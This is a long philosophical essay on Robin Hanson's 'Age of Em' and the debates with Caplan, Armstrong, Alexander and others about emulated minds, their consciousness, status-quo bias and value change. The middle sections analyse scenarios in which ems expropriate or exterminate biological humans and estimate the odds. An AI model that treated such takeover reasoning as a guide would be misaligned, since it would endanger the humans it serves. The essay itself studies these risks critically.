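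The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes this passage and accuses Hanson of missing a basic distinction. Copying genes is certainly different from copying minds. Suppose a woman has no children and spends her savings on making ems of herself. She leaves thousands of copies of her mind but none of her genes, so she has succeeded by one measure and failed by the other. Neither result determines what she ought to want.

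We can have reason to care about someone who isn't our descendant. Most people think a stranger's child matters, and so does a dog in pain. A family's recipe book is passed down through the generations, but nothing is good or bad for the book itself. So showing that ems inherit our minds or our culture doesn't show that their happiness counts, which depends on whether they have any. Descent might add the extra concern that parents have for their own children, and Hanson needs this mainly to persuade people who would otherwise put biological humans first.

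People may also judge the relationship differently depending on whether they are the biological human or the emulation. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, a reply to a review by Steve Fuller, Hanson mentions the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes a traveller apart and rebuilds her elsewhere. He says that only about half of those who imagine stepping in think the person who steps out will be them, while nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they were the person who stepped in. An em would likewise remember having been a biological human, so it might never doubt the connection, even if many biological humans saw it as a stranger.

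### The dispute over extinction

Caplan complained that *The Age of Em* treats ems as fully human and, by his estimate, spends only about 2 per cent of its length on anyone else. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that this was a matter of language and emphasis. He argued that a book that kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans during the em era anyway.

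Caplan found the second point bizarre. In a rejoinder at Econlib (2016), he observed that on Hanson's own account biological humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight, and he asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of religion and politics. An era that lasts a year or two leaves little time for children, but the sudden end of paid work for billions of people would still be a major change. According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan wanted more about humans because he doesn't think robots can be conscious. Caplan more or less agrees, saying that neglecting biological humans makes sense if ems are conscious but not otherwise.

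The disagreement sharpened when Hanson took only a tenth of a point off his score for the em world if biological humans died out after a year. Caplan replied at Econlib that their extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make it less of a disaster. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and he couldn't understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

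Hanson replied in the comments that such a view makes sense only to people who think that nothing is conscious or has moral value unless it contains many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of a human body's weight). He called this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". The joke works against anyone who thinks the material matters in itself. But Caplan could reply that the material matters because only living brains produce consciousness, or that humans may care specially about their own kind, and the joke doesn't address either argument.

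Hanson's other reply, that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm, is better than it first sounds. A tenth of a point is a hundredth of the distance between the worst possible future and the best. If the future could be vastly larger than the past, that hundredth might be greater than all the happiness in history so far. So Hanson is not indifferent to human extinction. But Caplan also objected to the idea that ems could make up for extinction, and Hanson's reply doesn't reduce that disagreement, because on his scores reaching the em stage is worth thirty such losses.

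One reader at Econlib asked how terrible it would be if everyone woke up tomorrow as software, mentally unchanged, with cheap robot bodies available. Another doubted that biological humans could go extinct for good once emulations existed. Making artificial sperm and eggs and assembling a human genome seems easier than scanning a brain, the reader argued, so emulations could bring the species back whenever they liked.

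Caplan's scenario, in which robots wipe out mankind, combines the killing of billions of people with the end of a species. The killing would be dreadful however valuable emulations are, and growing new babies afterwards would not help the dead. If everyone instead woke up as software, the species would be gone, but whether anyone had died would depend on what an emulation is. Caplan would say that everyone had died, and Hanson would probably say that no one had.

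### Whether an em would be conscious

Hanson and Caplan had argued years earlier about whether an upload of a person would still be that person. They were discussing cryonics, the practice of preserving a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of reviving the person later. Hanson wanted his brain cells preserved well enough for someone to upload him. Caplan told him that an upload would be "merely a simulation" and wouldn't be him. According to Foresight Institute's *Cryonics and Philosophy of Mind*, Hanson said that a sufficiently accurate simulation would be him. Caplan asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller".

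Hanson defends this answer in *Philosophy Kills*, arguing that a mind consists of the signals that brain cells send one another. The body constantly replaces its atoms without our noticing, and we notice some drugs only because they alter the signals. We also wouldn't notice if someone replaced the cells with very different parts that sent the same signals. If someone stopped all the signals, moved the information to new parts and restarted the signals there, the result would feel like the same person. Since we have never felt anything except the signals, he sees no reason to call the new parts a simulation and the old ones real.

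The weak step in the argument is inferring that an emulation still has feelings because it doesn't notice a change. An accurate emulation behaves as the original would, so it would report that everything felt normal. It would make the same report if it felt nothing, because there would then be nobody to notice the loss.

Caplan's view is also incomplete, because he needs a reason why copying everything a brain does would fail to copy its experience. When he wrote that ems wouldn't really be conscious, a reader asked which part of a human mind their makers would leave out. Hanson told another reader that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that one could remove while leaving the rest working.

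Philosophers disagree about whether emulations would be conscious. Functionalists think a mind depends on what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, so a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. John Searle thought that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, and that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anyone wet. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware. If it is correct, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

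David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020. About a third favoured functionalism, which was more popular than any rival view. About four in ten accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Only about a quarter thought a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain, and more than half thought she would die. But an em could be a new person and still be conscious, and its happiness would then count in Hanson's sum even though the original person was dead.

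If ems aren't conscious, Hanson's case fails and Caplan's verdict on extinction is easy to defend. Caplan predicts that most ems will effectively be slaves. Because he assumes they aren't conscious, he calls this "a great outcome" (Caplan 2016), in which humans are rich and safe and ems feel no pain.

If ems are conscious, the same future contains trillions of slaves whose owners threaten them with horrible pain. Caplan's verdict on extinction would also depend on the premise that no amount of em happiness can compensate for losing biological humans, which he asserts without argument.

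Someone unsure whether ems would be conscious could multiply the ems' welfare by the probability that they are. In the earlier example, a trillion ems at +1 produce 1,000 billion units of welfare, and the humans they outlive would have had 400 billion. If the chance that ems are conscious is 40 per cent, the two expected totals are equal. With ten trillion ems, a 4 per cent chance would be enough. A total utilitarian might accept that reasoning, but few others would agree to give up every biological human for something that was 96 per cent likely to be worth nothing.

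### Rich retirees

None of this requires biological humans to die out, and Hanson hopes that people who own capital will grow rich along with the em economy. If the economy doubled every month, a $100 holding that kept pace with it would be worth about $1.7 billion after two years. Caplan thinks it is silly to worry about such people losing their central role. He compares them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars.

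However, human shareholders would depend on em managers who think a thousand times faster than they do. One of Caplan's readers noted that an owner who checked on the business once a day would leave the ems alone for years of their own time. The owners would have to trust the ems to keep respecting their property.

Hanson's reasons for expecting this go back to the 1994 essay, where he asked why short people don't get together one night and kill all the tall people. Part of his answer was that short people have tall friends and would have to worry about who came next, perhaps the blond people. His comparison with today's retirees is similar. Workers could take everything retirees own, but that would threaten the legal and financial system workers also rely on. Ems would never become biological humans, but they would retire, and a retired em running slowly on its savings would be just as easy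 to rob.

This is why Hanson thinks shared law matters more than shared values. *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among very capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree would look for familiar people, low prices and safety from theft, and would care little about surveys of the inhabitants' values. If robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves, he thinks we could prosper in whatever strange world they made. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours, though they might lose luxuries such as sea views. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also suggests that older generations could use enforceable contracts to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties.

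The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in episode 44 of AXRP (2025) that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would make them less likely to attack humanity. In 1994, Hanson similarly warned against treating ems as property or taxing them especially heavily.

The law would have to protect people who own nothing as well as those who own a lot. Hanson and Hughes argued about this in emails that the Journal of Evolution and Technology later published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). James Hughes, a bioethicist, had written a book that called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" where a few successful ems rule the rest. Hanson denied predicting a ruling elite, and said that if he took sides, it was with the ems, because they were poorer than the humans.

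Hughes found the scenario frightening because he felt that "unaccountable elites" were already deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, with money going from rich to poor whether they were ems or humans. Hanson questioned who would count as poor. A typical em would have far less income than a typical human but would also need far less to live on, and an em with little money might belong to an enormously successful clan. He argued that taxing ems to support unemployed humans would usually mean taking from the poor to help the relatively rich.

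Hughes also favoured limiting copies, arguing that only existing people have rights. Hanson answered with a more general statement of his values than he later gave on LessWrong. He wrote that creating lives worth living "should count as a moral good thing", and that the Repugnant Conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him. On this view, any policy that greatly raised em wages had the drawback of preventing vast numbers of ems from existing, though that drawback was not necessarily decisive.

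He then considered humans who cost more to keep alive than ems do. He thought their greater needs should count for something, but for much less if they were expensive to help because they had refused to become ems. Hughes partly agreed, but he saw a political problem in treating everyone who stays biological as undeserving. A deeper problem is that, to someone who thinks uploading is death, an offer of help on condition that she uploads is an offer to kill her. Humans without capital would rely on the generosity of ems, nearly all of whom would presumably regard uploading as survival.

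### The odds of expropriation

Caplan argued that even the rich retirees would soon lose everything. A human year would contain millennia of em history, so a danger that seemed small to ems could seem very large to humans. He supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and put the resulting chance for one human year at around 40 per cent.

He doesn't say how many generations he had in mind, but 100 gives his answer. If the chance of expropriation in a generation is 0.005, the chance of getting through it safely is 0.995. The chance of getting through 100 in a row is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times:

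1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.606 = 0.394

A hundred generations of 25 years is 2,500 years, more than Hanson's typical em would experience in a calendar year. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year would contain about 40 such generations, and the risk would be 18 per cent. Over a two-year era, the risk would be 33 per cent.

| Chance per em generation | Over 40 generations | Over 100 generations |
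|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 55% | 87% |

Caplan invented the 0.5 per cent, so the 40 per cent is only an illustration. But 0.5 per cent isn't obviously pessimistic. It implies one expropriation every 200 generations on average, or about every 5,000 years, and few groups of absentee owners have kept their property for even 500 years.

The calculation also assumes that the generations are independent, so that a long period of peace is no evidence that the next generation will be peaceful. That may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that em law is solid and ems will never expropriate humans, and a 10 per cent chance that it is fragile and each generation has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent. But the total risk after 100 generations is only about 10 per cent, because it can never exceed the chance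 that the law is fragile.

The danger could also grow. At Bet On It, Caplan argues that within a few generations ems would form a separate identity and social network. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth but no longer contribute anything. If the risk per generation rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent over 100 generations, the cumulative risk would be about 63 per cent.

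Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could, since "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He said his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the era, and he wanted to know why if it was wrong.

Some of Hanson's remarks weaken this hope. He wrote in 1994 that violence is more common between groups who live apart and have different cultures, and that the best way to keep the peace with ems would be to integrate them fully with everyone else. Yet in the book, biological humans live far from the em cities, and friendships between humans and ems would be difficult when the em experienced years between visits. Fear of being the next group targeted also protects biological humans less than it protects tall people,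 because ems could seize the property of everyone with a biological body without threatening any em. Hanson also conceded to Fuller that, with enough change, ems might come to see biological humans more as we see animals.

Hanson's argument requires emulations to share enough of our minds and feelings to count as our descendants. People with such minds and feelings have often robbed rich minorities who lived apart from them, so Hanson can't rely on Caplan's claim that docile emulations would never rebel.

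## The charge that critics favour the status quo

A reader could accept that ems would be conscious, content and respectful of human property, and still recoil from the em world. Hanson suspects that such readers are attached to how people live now. If he is right, their reaction is poor evidence that the em world would be bad.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status-quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Someone with this bias favours a world because it already exists. A person can prefer the present world without being biased, since it may be better. A critic of the em world would be biased if she would have judged it less harshly had she grown up in it, and if nothing about the two worlds justified that difference in judgement.

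Hanson has accused his critics of several things that resemble status-quo bias, but he does not use that term when he makes the charge in his book, in his exchange with Armstrong or in his reply to Alexander. The label is an interpretation, though he knew the idea, since Bostrom and Ord thank him for his comments on their paper on it.

### Hanson's versions of the charge

To Hanson, Armstrong seemed to think that the typical human life in history, like the typical animal's life, had not been worth living. Hanson reasoned that Armstrong presumably thought his own life was worth living, so he must regard people like himself as a rare exception and would be wary of descendants who lived more like his ancestors than like him. Hanson concluded that Armstrong most wanted to "stop change enough" to keep people like himself dominant.

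The charge accuses Armstrong of favouring his own kind, which is a motive but not necessarily an error. It also does not follow that he favours the status quo. Someone who thinks most past lives were bad and his own is good might want future lives to be better still, which would take a great deal of change. Armstrong replied that he wanted that kind of change.

In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson levels the charge at everyone. He says his readers would shudder at their farming ancestors' attitudes to slavery, war, religion and marriage, and at many habits of the foragers before them. He thinks attitudes changed more because people adapted to new situations than because of moral progress, which is how most people explain the difference. Our descendants will adapt to their own situations, so much of what they do will seem wrong to us, just as we would have seemed weird to our distant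 ancestors. He begins the book with Herodotus's remark that everyone thinks his own native customs are the best.

This version comes closest to a charge of bias, because it implies that we mistake what suits us for what is right. But it applies equally to ems. If attitudes are mostly adaptations, ems would approve of em life because they had adapted to it, and their approval would be no better evidence than our disapproval. Hanson recommends looking at the em era as its typical residents would, which is a good way to notice one's own assumptions, but the residents would have assumptions too.

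Hanson also argues that the present is a poor guide to what is normal. By his figures, about 20 billion people have lived in the industrial era, and 50 to 100 billion lived in the farming era before it. He calls our time a "dreamtime", in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that does little to help them survive or reproduce. His main example is the low birth rate in rich countries. He expects the dreamtime to end and most people to live near subsistence again. On this view, anyone who prefers the present to the em world is defending an unusual period, though that period may still be better than the norm.

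### Foragers and farmers

In his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander "leans forager", which he treats as roughly the same as being liberal. Foragers live by hunting and gathering, as all humans did until about 10,000 years ago. Hanson uses the word for values he thinks we inherited from them.

In a 2010 blog post collected in *Our Past*, Hanson describes two types of people and asks readers which they respect more. Type A people travel more, work fewer hours and spend more time on music and stories. They are relaxed about sex and divorce, like to share and dislike domination. Type B people work long hours at tedious jobs, control themselves, stay faithful to their spouses and communities, believe in powerful gods and accept authority. Hanson reveals only after these descriptions that type A are foragers and type B are farmers.

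He thinks farming required behaviour that felt unnatural to foragers, and that farming societies enforced it through fear. People who broke the rules feared angry gods and exclusion from the community, which could kill someone close to starvation. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, also from 2010, he argues that these pressures affected the poor more strongly, so people return to forager ways as industry makes them rich. He makes an exception for schools and workplaces, where ranking and obedience help create wealth. Since ems would be poor, he expects the old pressures to work on them. He suggests in *Our Past* that religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves arrived.

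Calling Alexander a forager is not quite the same as accusing him of favouring the status quo, because the love of leisure that Hanson attributes to him is far older than the society he lives in. Hanson complains that Alexander mourns the loss of forager ways and does not think our greater numbers, comfort and lifespan make up for it, but the two may simply disagree about what matters.

The theory behind the label is also speculative. Hanson based it on a year of reading about foragers and on its rough match with differences between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Even if the theory correctly explains why people love leisure, they may still be right to love it.

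### What the experiments found

There is good evidence that people tend to stick with what they have. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision and listed the options. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderately risky company, a riskier one, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments and would cost almost nothing to move.

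Of the students who inherited cash, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. The figure was 47 per cent among those whose great-uncle had already bought the bonds, and 21 per cent among those whose great-uncle had bought something else. These groups were small, and only 19 students inherited the bonds, but most of the options in the questionnaire followed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the results into a formula:

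share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it from a neutral list

If half of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 59 per cent would choose it as the status quo. The advantage shrinks as the option becomes more popular. Suppose that 90 per cent of people prefer the present world to the em world. If the formula applied, about 88 per cent would prefer it if neither world already existed. A bias of this size could change the majority view when opinion is closely divided, but it could not explain why nearly everyone disliked something. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life, and students' choices between imaginary investments are a poor guide to how attached people are to a whole way of life.

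The status quo also influenced students who had to choose a quantity. They played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and nearby farms during a drought. On average, students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000.

Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which electricity customers in California faced something more like a choice between ways of life. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep their less reliable supply, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

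A poll of humans and ems might likewise find that each group preferred its own kind of life, but this would not show that either was biased. The electricity customers presumably wanted much the same things from a power supply, whereas selection would have favoured ems who liked em life, so humans and ems might each be right about what suited them.

Bostrom and Ord distinguish bias from affection. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. The students may simply have grown fond of their mugs, which is no mistake. Someone who likes her own way of life need not be making a mistake either, unless she treats her fondness as proof that other ways of life are worse.

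More recent work supports the original findings, with one exception. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of online participants, of 311 and 316 people. They thought the original experiments were too small, with on average little better than an even chance of detecting effects of the size originally reported. They found support for the bias in the questions about dividing a safety budget, investing an inheritance and choosing a college job, but little in the one about the colour of a new car.

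Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the exception. Changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing, and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. Someone who imagines moving to another college may think of the trouble of moving house and the risk of disliking the new job, even if they are not part of the question. Some of the apparent bias in these experiments could therefore be sensible caution. Caution would matter far more for the em world, which nobody has lived in and which might be impossible to undo.

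### What people look for in a future society

*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), which Hanson cites in his book, provides a different kind of evidence, about the standards people use to judge a future. Participants in its eight studies, 595 in total, imagined society in 2050 after one change, such as limiting climate change, relaxing abortion laws, legalising marijuana or giving more power to a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in such things as crime, inequality, technology and people's warmth and morality.

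The participants cared most about kindness and honesty, but Hanson adds in *Choices* that they gave some weight to self-discipline, humility, respect for tradition, equality, meaning in life and the environment. This does not look like simple attachment to the present, because if people mainly wanted the future to resemble today, we might expect them to value respect for tradition more than kindness.

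By this standard, the em world should do rather well. In the *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that ems will be more honest, agreeable, cooperative and law-abiding than people today. Readers who dislike the em world anyway may care more about familiarity than the survey suggests, doubt that ems would be so pleasant, or think that kindness does not make up for endless work. We cannot tell which from the survey, because legal marijuana is a much smaller departure from the present than a society of copied minds.

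### The reversal test

Experimenters can detect status-quo bias by changing which option counts as the existing one. They can't do this when the existing option is the real world, so Bostrom and Ord devised a test that only requires asking questions. Their example is a critic who thinks that raising human intelligence by safe and affordable means would be bad on the whole.

Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. We can ask her whether it would be good to lower it. She will probably say no, which commits her to the view that intelligence is at a local optimum, a level where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and few of them are likely to be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if today's level were one. She therefore needs to explain why it is. If she can't, we have reason to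 suspect that she prefers this level because it is the status quo.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, faced a similar problem in a report on medical enhancement. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less to those who lived them, but said it would not favour shorter lives and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse should explain why.

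Critics can sometimes give a good reason for preferring the status quo. Evolution, for example, has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Switching a country to a better system of measurement might be more trouble than it was worth. A change might also offer a small likely benefit but risk a large harm. Other critics avoid the charge because they would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes letting parents choose their children's genes, but he also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children, so his view is at least consistent.

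Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, for critics who appeal to the costs or risks of change. Suppose that a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want the therapy, which would keep intelligence where it was. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level if nobody does anything. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the government should put more poison in the water to prevent this.

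Nearly everyone would say no to poisoning the water. Leaving the water alone has the same result as giving people the therapy when there had never been any poison, so there is a strong reason to think that giving the therapy in that case would be good too. The example separates two ideas of the status quo. Accepting the therapy keeps intelligence at the same level, while leaving the water alone lets events take their course. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to poison the water has already weighed the risks and drawbacks of having cleverer people, so she cannot easily object to the original therapy on those grounds.

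### Applying the test to the em world

The reversal test requires something that can increase or decrease, such as the pace at which values change. Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad if attitudes to family, work and death changed much faster than they do now. We should ask her whether it would be good if they changed more slowly.

If she says yes, perhaps because people need time to notice their mistakes, she passes the test. She may be wrong to want less change, but she is not treating today's pace as ideal. Hanson thought Armstrong wanted to stop change, and anyone who wanted that would pass easily.

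If she says no, perhaps because slower change would have made slavery last longer, she has to explain why today's pace is about right. She could argue that faster change leaves too little time to correct mistakes and slower change leaves old mistakes in place too long. But a farmer in 1700 could have made the same argument for the pace he was used to, so she would still need a reason to think that these dangers balance at today's pace rather than at half or twice that pace.

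The em world, however, might change values far more than twice as fast. Biological humans might see a thousand years of em history pass in a single year. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. A critic can accept that slightly faster change might be an improvement and still think that a thousandfold increase would go far past the best rate.

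It also matters whose experience of time we use to measure change. Hanson expects the em world to seem more stable to a typical em than ours does to us. Ems' values might change more slowly than ours do, measured by the time ems experience. Biological humans could therefore find the pace of change alarming while ems found it slow.

The test works even less well for other features of the em world. There are no ems today, so their share of the world's minds cannot fall, and there is no opposite change to consider. Wages can move in both directions, but most people who dislike the idea of subsistence wages would be glad to see wages rise, so the test gives no reason to think they are biased in favour of today's pay.

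The em world would change wages, bodies, population, leisure and death together. We could test each change separately, but their effects depend on one another. A fall to subsistence wages would be worse for people who could go hungry than for ems, who could not. The package also has no obvious opposite. The opposite might be a world of fewer, richer people with more leisure, which many critics would probably like. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

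### Fear of AI and the long reflection

Hanson later extended the charge to people who fear AI and to those who want humanity to pause and think. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson suggests that most fear of AI may be fear of future change in general. Hanson argues that human values have already changed enormously, so people who worry about AI's values should explain what makes AI different. When the researcher Katja Grace says she wants what she values to last, he asks how much of it has to last. She might not mind losing a particular song if hip hop survived, or losing hip hop if music survived, and he sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Hanson has also criticised Toby Ord's "long reflection", the idea that humanity might spend centuries working out what it values before making irreversible choices. He argued that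 preventing lasting change for so long would require something like a world government, and that people might grow so used to a static world that they never ended the reflection. In an online discussion of this criticism, he said he would prefer an unconstrained em era to a reflection that lasted for ever. Another participant used the phrase "status-quo bias", but thought Hanson had underestimated how common it is. The participant pointed out that most of human history was nearly static, so people might be well suited to a world that hardly changed.

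## How critics answer the charge

Critics of the em world have been accused of being attached to a familiar way of life. Some of their answers deny this, and others admit it and ask what is wrong with it. Stuart Armstrong and Scott Alexander answered Hanson directly. Other writers were discussing AI, human enhancement or animals, but critics of ems can use their arguments too.

### Wanting change in another direction

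Hanson had said that Armstrong probably wanted people like himself to stay dominant. Armstrong replied that he would "eagerly embrace" a world with no mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him, if that would avoid the Malthusian future. He wanted more excitement, freedom and fun, and objected only to change towards a world full of death in which individuals had little choice.

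This answer passes the reversal test, because Armstrong doesn't treat the present as ideal. He opposes less freedom and more death but would welcome the reverse. He hardly minds whether future people resemble him.

The answer holds only if Armstrong means what he says and if the em world would have less freedom and more death. Nobody can check his sincerity, since he sacrifices nothing by giving up a place in an imaginary world. Hanson disputes this description of the em world. He thinks that ems need not experience the end of a copy as death, and that early ems would choose whether to be copied. Armstrong could reply that selection would soon fill the world with ems who always agree to be copied, so their agreement would not show that they had much choice.

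A better reply for Hanson's side is that Armstrong offered to give up only things he didn't value. A devout farmer in 1700 might have said he would welcome a world without farmers or Englishmen, as long as it had more piety and obedience. He would pass the reversal test too, even though his standards came from his upbringing. The test can't show whether people would care about something if they had grown up somewhere else.

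But everyone's standards have an origin, including Hanson's view that it is better for more worthwhile lives to exist. Armstrong convincingly denies that he wants to stop change, but his answer is a weaker objection to Hanson's ranking. Someone could want far more freedom and fun than ems would have and still prefer the em world to a future where humanity never builds ems and eventually dies out.

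Hanson had also suggested that Armstrong might doubt whether his own existence justified the suffering his ancestors went through to produce him. A participant in the discussion answered that a moral theory doesn't have to guide choices about the past and only has to be consistent about the future. That is reasonable for the past, because nobody can now decide whether Bronze Age farmers should have lived. But if the future may contain trillions of people who work as hard as those farmers did, a critic does have to decide whether such lives are worth creating.

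### Holding on to provincial values

Alexander doesn't claim to be as adaptable as Armstrong. In his Slate Star Codex review, he agrees with Hanson that our traditionalist ancestors would have been as horrified by our era as some of us are by the em world. He then asks whether, at some point, a person may say that her values are "provincial and arbitrary" but they are hers, and that she will defend them no matter what. He calls this a Lovecraftian argument, after the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.

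The argument depends on the premise that learning where a value came from is not, by itself, a reason to drop it. A mother who learns that evolution favoured women who loved their children doesn't love her daughter any less. People also can't choose their values without relying on values they already hold. To change Alexander's mind, Hanson would have to appeal to some other value, perhaps the good of trillions of worthwhile lives. Our concern for that is as much a product of history as our love of leisure.

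Anyone can offer this defence. A slave owner in 1800 could have admitted that his values were provincial and sworn to defend them, and so could an em who despised leisure. The defence can't show that Alexander is right about the em world. He may not need it to, since he is only denying that he must abandon his values on learning that they are provincial. But he would then have little to tell a contented em except that he would have preferred a world without her. His willingness to make "any sacrifice of blood or tears" also goes further than the argument supports, because his values presumably include not hurting people, and that would include conscious ems.

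Alexander also attacks those who approve of future values in advance. They reason that their ancestors would have disapproved of racial equality and secularism, and would have been wrong, so whatever our descendants believe will be better than what we believe. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a typical future of starships and alien confederations, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining this. Alexander concludes that people stay relaxed about future values by picturing only values slightly more progressive than their own and shouting down anyone who pictures something worse.

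This is a good argument against trusting moral change in general, but it mostly doesn't apply to Hanson, who doesn't use past moral progress as evidence that the future will be good. Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even people who say such things don't upset them, but he is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself.

### What unguided change could lose

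Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future whose goals are not inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He was not discussing ems, though he and Hanson both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias at the time. He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like us, enjoyed things we can't imagine and lived lives we could never understand, but he thinks we will get a wonderful future of that kind only if something like our values guides its development.

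Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and losing just one can ruin the whole. A powerful mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted our feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real might enjoy the sense of discovering something or helping a friend without doing either. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

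Yudkowsky also answers people who hope that values will change for the better without guidance. He argues that we need a standard to tell an improvement from a mere change, and the only one we have is in our own heads. If that standard disappeared, no one would want to restore it.

Hanson wrote in the comments that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that the path evolution took looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. He thought another evolved species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have our desire for novelty, and would be unlikely to have a sense of humour. An em, as a copy of a person, would start with all of these.

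Ems would therefore meet Yudkowsky's condition better than almost any other successor, at least at first. The danger would come later, from selection and mind tweaks. A contract lawyer who never got bored with the same clause would be worth more to an employer than one who did, so competition might remove boredom, the value in Yudkowsky's example, early on.

According to Lantz, Hanson expects many of our values to last because they serve a purpose. Two of Yudkowsky's readers had argued about a similar idea, using the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a formula of some 8,000 parts. One said that programmers could replace the formula as long as they remembered that the aim was to win. The other asked them to imagine that Deep Blue had feelings and loved applying the old formula. Replacing it would then take away everything Deep Blue cared about, even if the new formula won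 every game. In the same way, competition might keep the useful effects of curiosity or friendship but find more efficient ways to produce them.

Yudkowsky's examples assume that one mind controls everything, so a value missing from that mind is missing everywhere. The em world would contain many clans, and if one lost interest in novelty, the others could still keep theirs. But if losing that interest made the clan's members cheaper to employ, the clans that kept it would shrink. Yudkowsky therefore gives critics a reason to worry about the later em era that doesn't depend on loving the present. But he doesn't show that a small change in values would usually be a disaster, and most of human history suggests it wouldn't.

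### Reasons to keep what already exists

Suppose a museum could replace a great painting with a slightly better one, but only by burning the original. Many people would refuse, even if they knew the new painting was better.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude as a general principle, without discussing ems. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and in both cases we care about more than how much value it contains. Cohen adds that we have to accept some things as given. He did not regard this bias as absolute, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, so a large enough improvement could still justify a replacement.

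In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that status-quo bias is sometimes fully rational. In one of his examples, the biblical story of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has every reason to wish that his first children had lived. In a contrasting example, a genie offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, with no cost or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Neither side of the road is valuable in itself, so nothing of value would be lost.

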